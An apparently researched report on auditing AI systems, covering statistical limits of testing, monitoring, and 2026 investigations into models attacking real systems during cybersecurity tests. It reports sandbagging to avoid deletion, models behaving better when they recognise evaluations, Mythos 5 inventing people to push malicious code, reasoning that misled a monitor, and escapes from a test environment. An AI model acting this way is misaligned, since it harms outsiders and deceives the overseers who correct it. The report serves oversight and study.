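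Let *p* be the chance that a model fails on any one use, and let *n* be the number of independent tests. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a high failure rate would be unlikely to pass every test. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So −*np* ≈ −3, and:

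*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) derives the rule of three from the same equation. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a clean run is weak evidence for one over the other. A model that fails on 0.01% of uses, or 100 times a day, has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The auditor would need three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

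The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and worded each in 100 ways. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the auditor has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

An audit also counts only the failures it detects. UK AISI built an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and warned that the monitor might miss some cases, so its counts were lower bounds. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%.

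The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 tests are short conversations, but in 1% of real uses the model works on a long task as an agent, and it fails in 5% of those. At a million uses a day, that is 500 failures a day, and the auditor could test any number of short conversations without seeing one.

### Weak tests, and models that recognise them

Testers can miss a dangerous ability because they don't try hard enough to bring it out, a problem known as weak elicitation. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while an attacker who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance. An attacker with better tools or prompts would need fewer attempts. Axios reported in July 2026 that outside testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its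 usage limit, so some of them may get too few attempts to find rare failures.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who searched its output for signs of recognition would usually have found none.

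There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Hobbhahn described more direct evidence in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Such a model would look safer in tests than it is in use.

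There is less evidence that models deliberately hide their abilities without some cue. In late 2025, UK AISI found that models could underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Prompted and spontaneous underperformance can be hard to tell apart. In an experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test after reading a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

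Evaluation awareness also weakens the 3/*n* bound. If a model recognises 80% of 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 600 give information about its ordinary behaviour. The bound rises to 0.5%, or 5,000 failures a day. This is a pessimistic case, because a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour.

A model's behavior can also depend on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when users seemed to work at AI labs, so testers who appear to work in AI may see a slightly more careful model than the public does. More realistic tests can help, and AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to avoid inconsistencies in a test's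 data and tool responses that could show the model it is being tested.

### Unforeseen risks and later changes

An auditor can't write a test for a failure nobody has imagined, as developers found when AutoGPT turned text-only models into agents. Open-ended tasks leave some room for surprises. METR used eight in its pilot, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. A broader audit team would also help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team.

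Audit results also apply only to the version the auditor examined. A hash can show that a company is still using the same weights, but it won't change if the company connects the model to customers' email, loosens a filter or rewrites the model's standing instructions.

### Monitoring as a continuing audit

Monitoring during deployment can catch some of these problems because it examines real use. It works as an ongoing proactive audit if the auditor decides in advance what to check, which requirements to apply and which results will lead to action.

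At the bank, the audit department could sample 50 rejected applications every week and check the log for each. It could also watch for drift, a change over time in the people or data the tool handles, or in its results. A tool that worked well on graduates may do worse once the bank uses it to hire drivers. The department could also specify what triggers a new audit, such as a new version of the model, a new type of job, or a quarter in which women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's. Checking this monthly would produce many false alarms if only 20 women applied each month, because one extra rejection would lower their selection rate by five percentage points.

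AI developers combine several kinds of monitoring. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic checks on employees' use of its coding tool, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and channels for outside users to report problems. Even this many checks can leave gaps. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing one in its weapons classifiers.

People can read only a small share of what agents do. Suppose reviewers at a developer read 50 agent runs a week, chosen at random. If one run in 1,000 involved serious misbehaviour, they would see one case every 20 weeks on average. It therefore makes sense for software to scan everything it can and send the most suspicious runs to people. The reviewers should still read some runs at random, because those runs can reveal what the software misses.

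Experts disagree about how much such sampling can achieve. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right. Records of real use show how a model behaves now, but only a test can show how it might behave with a tool the company hasn't yet given it. Monitoring methods are also immature. O'Brien reports that NIST found broad agreement on the need to monitor deployed systems, but few validated methods and no settled terminology.

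### Can testing keep pace?

Most of the recent evidence suggests that testing is falling behind. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. These accounts aren't a measured trend, and Axios doesn't say how many testers had this experience. The evidence that tests are becoming more expensive is more specific. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against governments.

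Specialists inside and outside government report difficulties in measuring and monitoring AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) draw on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. According to AIAIAI.FYI, UK AISI warned policymakers in December 2026 that monitoring was advancing too slowly compared with the models.

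Outside assessors have gained much better access, but this hasn't solved the measurement problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, by which time a typical developer would have been due to release another major model.

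The delay came partly from difficulty interpreting the evidence, even though Anthropic had given the assessors extensive unpublished information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

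## What starts a reactive audit, and how is it carried out?

A reactive audit starts when an injury, a complaint or a strange log entry reveals a failure that got past every test and monitor. The auditor knows that something went wrong, but has to work backwards to find out what happened, how often it has happened before, and why.

### What sets an investigation off

Harm is the most obvious trigger for a reactive audit. A near miss can reveal as much, because the fault is the same and only luck or an alert person prevented the damage. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. Complaints can together reveal a pattern when each person sees only their own case. A job applicant whose application the bank rejected unread, for instance, can't know that recruiters skipped others too. A whistleblower may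 report something that no outsider could see, such as a safety test that managers told staff to drop.

Governments can also demand an investigation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the US government's new AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said the task force acted because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They plan a reporting system but discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

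An incident at one company can start a reactive audit at another. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's models. The search was reactive because an incident prompted it, although Anthropic called it a "proactive review" and no victim had complained.

Many incident investigations aren't audits in the strict sense, because the investigators may have run the system themselves or may never compare events with a written requirement. These investigations follow much the same steps as audits.

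### Eight steps at the bank

Suppose an applicant complains in May that the bank rejected her without opening her file, in breach of its hiring policy.

| Step | What happens at the bank |
|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | The auditor copies the software's log, the model version, the cut-off score and the recruiters' emails before routine deletion removes any of them |
| Set the scope | The auditor decides to cover every rejection since the last software update, as well as hers |
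| Reconstruct events | Her application arrived at 16:50 on a Friday and landed in the bottom half of the ranking; a recruiter rejected it at 16:58 without opening it |
| Search for similar cases | The log shows 212 other rejections with no opened file |
| Find the causes | The update added a button that rejects a whole page of applicants at once, and managers had set recruiters a daily target |
| Correct | Management removes the button and drops the target, and recruiters read the neglected files |
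| Notify | The bank tells the applicants, and any regulator that the law requires it to tell |
| Verify | Three months later, the auditor samples new rejections to check that recruiters opened the files |

In practice the steps overlap. The bank might disable the button on the first day, and it might have to notify a regulator before it knew the cause. But a hasty repair can destroy evidence. If the vendor retrained the model overnight, nobody could test the version that ranked her. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

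The search for similar cases is the easiest step to skip, because the original complaint already seems to be explained. A bank that stopped after working out what happened on one Friday afternoon could apologise, blame a hurried recruiter and leave the button in place.

### How soon a company must report

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU Code of Practice sets the deadline in days, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. California's SB 53 counts from when the developer discovers the incident.

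| Rule | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
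| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

Under the Code, a company sends its report to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These intervals are sensible because finding the cause of a complicated failure takes more than two days.

Article 73 sets its own deadlines for high-risk systems such as hiring tools: 15 days in general, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

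SB 53's deadlines cover fewer events than its title suggests. A "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

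If a model breaks into an unrelated company's computers but injures nobody, the incident probably meets none of these conditions. The Code's five-day category fits better, though a company could still argue that the breach was not "serious".

### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic did next. On 23 July, the company began reviewing records of Claude's cybersecurity evaluations, found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and halted all such evaluations the same day. By the following day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and began contacting the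 three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

All three incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

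Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for its fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and then got into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

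These incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. An auditor who read 3,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 12% chance of seeing any of the six. To find failures this rare, an investigator has to search all the records, so the result depends on which records the search covers.

### The transcripts that the search missed

In August, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, to share with METR for an independent investigation. They found a set that the July search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these runs also had internet access and contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after trying and failing to abort its task.

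Anthropic attributes the omission to its search method. Because there were many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it used an "agentic" search, in which an AI agent searches for the relevant records. This is faster than running the same fixed check on every record, but it is harder to know afterwards what the agent missed.

The July review's scope also had a weakness. It covered transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests had internet access. A list based on those beliefs was likely to miss some of the most important tests.

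The next search examined the contents of about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included training runs, logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

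This is a much better design, because a filter that uses little compute can check everything and leave careful reading for the cases that need it. But the filter would miss a model that did damage without accessing the internet, and the second stage could miss cases because it relies on one Claude model to judge another's conduct.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that found only half of all incidents would still have a one-in-16 chance of finding all four. These incidents also had a lot in common, since they all came from the same partner's tests. Anthropic could have learned more by planting invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

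### A second look at the causes

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had said there was no internet access, and Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the systems it found as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

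The company had meanwhile run experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as real.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. When the researchers included an unambiguous statement that the target was live, the model always abandoned its original approach, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls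 biased reasoning.

The most reassuring observation from July, which Anthropic made with some caution, was that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped by itself. This also became less reassuring when researchers replayed that moment, because the model kept attacking in most replays and so may have stopped the first time by luck.

In an experiment directly relevant to corrective action, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A developer who responded to the incident by adding one sentence to the start of a 30-hour task would therefore have little reason to expect it to work.

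Anthropic found no single root cause, but it traced part of the problem to one of its own training decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so the company chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An investigation that stopped at the faulty network connection would have missed this cause.

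Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes the company had made since the incidents, including monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet and requirements that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic also added impossible capture-the-flag tasks to its pre-release checks. In simulations of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models are clearly better, but they still take such actions too often for a verifier to confirm that the problem has been corrected.

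### An incident at the UK institute

On 28 July, the day after Anthropic notified Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute discovered an incident in its own tests when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a research system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using both automated scans and expert reading.

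In ten of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, starting three days before the alert. Nine of these runs used Mythos 5, out of the 43 in which the institute had tested it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. The tenth run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

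UK AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so the misconfigured connection that explained Anthropic's incidents played no part here. The institute openly accepted a share of the blame, saying it had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and had been too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of scope. The evaluation had no live monitoring, and the alert came from general security software. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders, because the instruction had not seemed necessary.

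The institute told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, about the incident before publishing its report. They worked together to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users it dealt with. The institute is also tightening its control of internet access, adding live monitoring, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It began auditing its past evaluations too, since reading all 122 runs of one exercise couldn't show whether the same thing had happened in earlier ones.

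### Where the two explanations differ

The institute and Anthropic then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and both published their findings on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports the institute's results. The researchers resumed the task from an edited summary of the model's earlier work, in a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials, even after they added 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. But when they only asked the model about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

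The institute calls this "motivated reasoning", which is close to Anthropic's term, "biased reasoning". The agreement gives the finding some support, but the two investigations were not fully independent. The teams shared findings as they worked, and both relied heavily on simulations that Anthropic's models helped to run and grade, so a blind spot in those models could have affected both sets of results.

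Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues disagree about why later Claude models do better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also noted. In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had suggested in September that improved training explained this kind of progress. Järviniemi and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. That suspicion appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs.

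Anthropic ran an experiment that the institute could not have run. It continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more of the alignment exercises. On a ten-point scale where lower is better, the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the exercises change how a model behaves in tests. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, and extra alignment exercises might also make a model better at recognising an alignment test, so the experiment doesn't resolve the institute's objection.

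The institute and Anthropic also favour different explanations for the biased reasoning. The institute hypothesises that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because those conclusions let them finish tasks. Anthropic found mild versions of the behaviour in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on. It takes this as a sign that its training doesn't directly reward them. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that they lack the training data needed to settle the question. Anthropic has better evidence on this question, but it also has a stronger interest in the answer.

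A verification figure also depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 scored 31% in Anthropic's simulations and 1% in the institute's. Anthropic counted several kinds of severely harmful action, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. The institute counted only runs that reached the last stage of one kind of attack. Both found Mythos 5 by far the worst of the Claude models, but an outsider's impression of whether the developer had fixed the problem would depend heavily on which Opus 5 figure they saw.

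### OpenAI, Meta and the rest of the summer

The Hugging Face incident, which set off these events, differed in that OpenAI's models got out of their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude went through a connection that somebody had left open. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation. According to the sources that Järviniemi and colleagues list, in September OpenAI issued notices about two further incidents, and Transluce reported that it had found signs of earlier hacking attempts by AI agents on a public website.

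Meta disclosed in August that a misconfigured outside test had led to an incident with its model Muse Spark 1.1. In September, Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. A second testing organisation disclosed incidents of its own on the same day as the UK institute, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

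Each company could reasonably have blamed its incident on a single bad setting. Together, the incidents point to a fault in how the industry ran its tests, with safeguards switched off and too little attention to where a capable model might go. No company could have established this from its own records, which is a good reason to publish investigation findings even when nobody outside has noticed the incident.

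Publication also lets a company choose how to present the incident. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said of the Hugging Face disclosure, "I think OpenAI wanted to spin what happened as a PR success", but he thought the attempt had failed, according to *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He also rejected the theory that developers set up their models to misbehave for publicity.

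### Cruise: one accident, two reviews

The 2026 incidents all happened during tests, but the robotaxi company Cruise had to investigate an injury on a public street. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

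The engineering firm Exponent examined Cruise's technology to determine why the car had moved again. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with officials and the public, including whether it had been honest with officials about the car's movement. Cruise published both reviews in January 2024.

Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the software was supposed to get the car out of traffic, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise had already recalled all 950 of its cars in November to change how the software responded to a crash.

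The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that Cruise's representatives already knew about the dragging when they met officials on 3 October, but planned to rely on the video to show it. They played or tried to play the video, though a poor internet connection interfered in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. Cruise also kept giving journalists an account that left it out. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

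The second review mattered at least as much as the first, because California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October partly because state officials believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. A purely technical investigation would have fixed the software without changing the habits that had lost Cruise the regulators' trust.

The review by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise's side had hired, disclosed much that embarrassed its client, including that Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency omitted the dragging. Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view of the company's intent than the firm had. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

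### What an investigation can't recover

A reactive audit depends on records kept from before the incident. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had stored them. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The January incident surfaced in August, so a company that kept its records for only six months would probably have deleted the evidence.

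Even a complete transcript of what a model did and wrote does not reliably show what the model believed. Anthropic had to retract an explanation because it had assumed otherwise. A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Investigators would benefit from reviewing the record both with and without the model's reasoning.

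Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. The decision to allow open internet access looks careless to an investigator who knows it ended in an attack on a stranger, but the institute's staff had seen little reason until then to expect an unsanctioned action. There was none in 112 of the institute's 122 runs. A fair reviewer asks what people knew when they made the decision, and whether they should have reconsidered it as models became more capable.

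Hindsight can also make a fix look more effective than it is. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after it knew what to look for. Its results for older safeguards are more informative. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding tool would have stopped two of the three main incidents and mostly missed the third.

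Lawyers may advise a company not to speculate about causes in writing, since victims and prosecutors could use the document. Investigators may then choose the vaguest wording that the evidence allows, or report only to the board. A company can also have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic initially released just one lightly redacted transcript, because the others could have exposed the organisations that Claude had attacked.

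The company under investigation usually decides how far the investigation goes. Anthropic chose which transcripts to search, what counted as "similar or worse severity", and which incidents to study in depth. It gave the January incident less attention than the others because, it said, it had found the incident recently and the model was an early version of an older one. Those reasons are fair, but Anthropic itself judged that they justified less attention. The terms of an outside review matter as much as the reviewers' skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it made no redactions.

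For the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR broader access for an initial eight weeks. METR could talk to employees who were free to share confidential information, and could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. With only the transcripts of the four incidents, METR could check Anthropic's explanation of them but could not find any others.

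## How reliable is self-assessment?

Outsiders can't check most of what a company concludes about itself. The conclusion may still be right, but they can't tell whether the company would have reached a different one if the facts had been worse. There are four separate reasons for doubt:

1. The company writes the criteria and can revise them.
2. It chooses what to examine.
3. It interprets evidence that could support more than one conclusion.
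4. It gains from a favourable result.

A self-assessment can be unreliable even when the organization is honest. Suppose a bank reports that its hiring tool treats men and women fairly. The bank may have widened the permitted gap in selection rates last month, checked only graduate jobs, or attributed a gap in one department to chance. Its finding also saves it the cost of a new tool. A law that fixed the permitted gap would address only the first of these four problems.

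### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the changes to the company's safety policy since its February report. Two of them rewrote capability thresholds.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In the February version, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic raised the level of help required, so a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. It also lowered the level of potential harm required to damage on the scale of COVID-19.

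Anthropic said it changed the wording to better match the threat it worries about. The policy describes scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing these weapons, so a model that supplies that expertise matters more than one that speeds up people who already have it. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as the primary scenario but worries about a threshold that ignores every other route to a weapon.

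The change in the threshold's wording may have affected the result. According to The Next Web, the August report says Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant attackers but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, significant help might have been enough to meet it, depending on how much damage the attackers could then do.

The other threshold concerns automated AI research. The February version covered any model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI improves. The two differ because progress also depends on things like computing power. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

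In July Anthropic revised the threshold again, to deal with a harder case. Suppose AI capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on some index. Chips have since become scarce, which would have cut the rise to 5 points, but AI tools have kept it at 10. AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise be, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the chip shortage and the gains from AI could go on cancelling out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

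That reasoning is sound as long as chips stay scarce. If the shortage ended, progress could jump to 20 points a year. The policy covers progress Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so a careful assessor could warn of the jump in advance, but only by correctly forecasting the chip supply.

The July version took effect on the 8th, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the wording to get a better result, though the company published both the change and its reasons. Anthropic could have reduced the doubt by assessing its models under both wordings.

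### Breaking a rule, then relaxing it

Anthropic had revised its rules in similar circumstances before. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Others were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for, which was meant to cover a model trained with six times as much effective computing power.

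The new policy extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic said that the short interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that the science of testing wasn't advanced enough to set a precise buffer. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

Both explanations are plausible, since a bad rule sometimes causes a failure. But relaxing a rule removes the nonconformity whether or not it makes anyone safer, so an auditor needs evidence for the new rule that is independent of the company's difficulty in meeting the old one.

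Critics and defenders of these revisions disagree about what a commitment is for. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund think it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

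Even Mowshowitz doesn't want companies to freeze their rules. He points out that a company that can never relax a rule will never dare to write a strict one. He wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when an imminent event prompts them, and he thinks companies should sometimes keep following a rule they have come to regard as silly. He now expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if its model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, what a company does will depend more on its judgement at the time than on its thresholds.

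### What the company leaves out

A company can keep its criteria fixed and still apply them too narrowly. Anthropic wrote in its February report that it was focusing on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. That was a reasonable way to begin, but the company later said the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although people reached the models through them.

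These were the platforms on which contractors chatted with models without Anthropic's weapons classifiers. According to The Next Web, the gap stayed hidden because a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the unfiltered chats never reached reviewers. Around 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers.

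When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model read every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

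The company raised its February rating and also concluded that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about. That conclusion matters more than the search's reassuring results, because the February assessors could not have rated a gap they didn't know to look for.

Other omissions are deliberate. The August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk. Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that such attacks might not be catastrophic enough by themselves. He also criticises the report's treatment of misalignment, which covers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe on purpose but leaves out harm from carelessness or honest mistakes. He argues that a company can prepare for the eight dangers on its own list, so doing well against them is weak evidence that it is ready for dangers it didn't list.

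### Evidence that points both ways

The August report contains two very different measurements of Model 2, the unreleased internal model. On Anthropic's general capability index, it scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with wide error bars. Mowshowitz reckons this is only about a month of progress, and probably an underestimate. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. An assessor could therefore see the improvement as small or large, depending on which measurement they emphasised.

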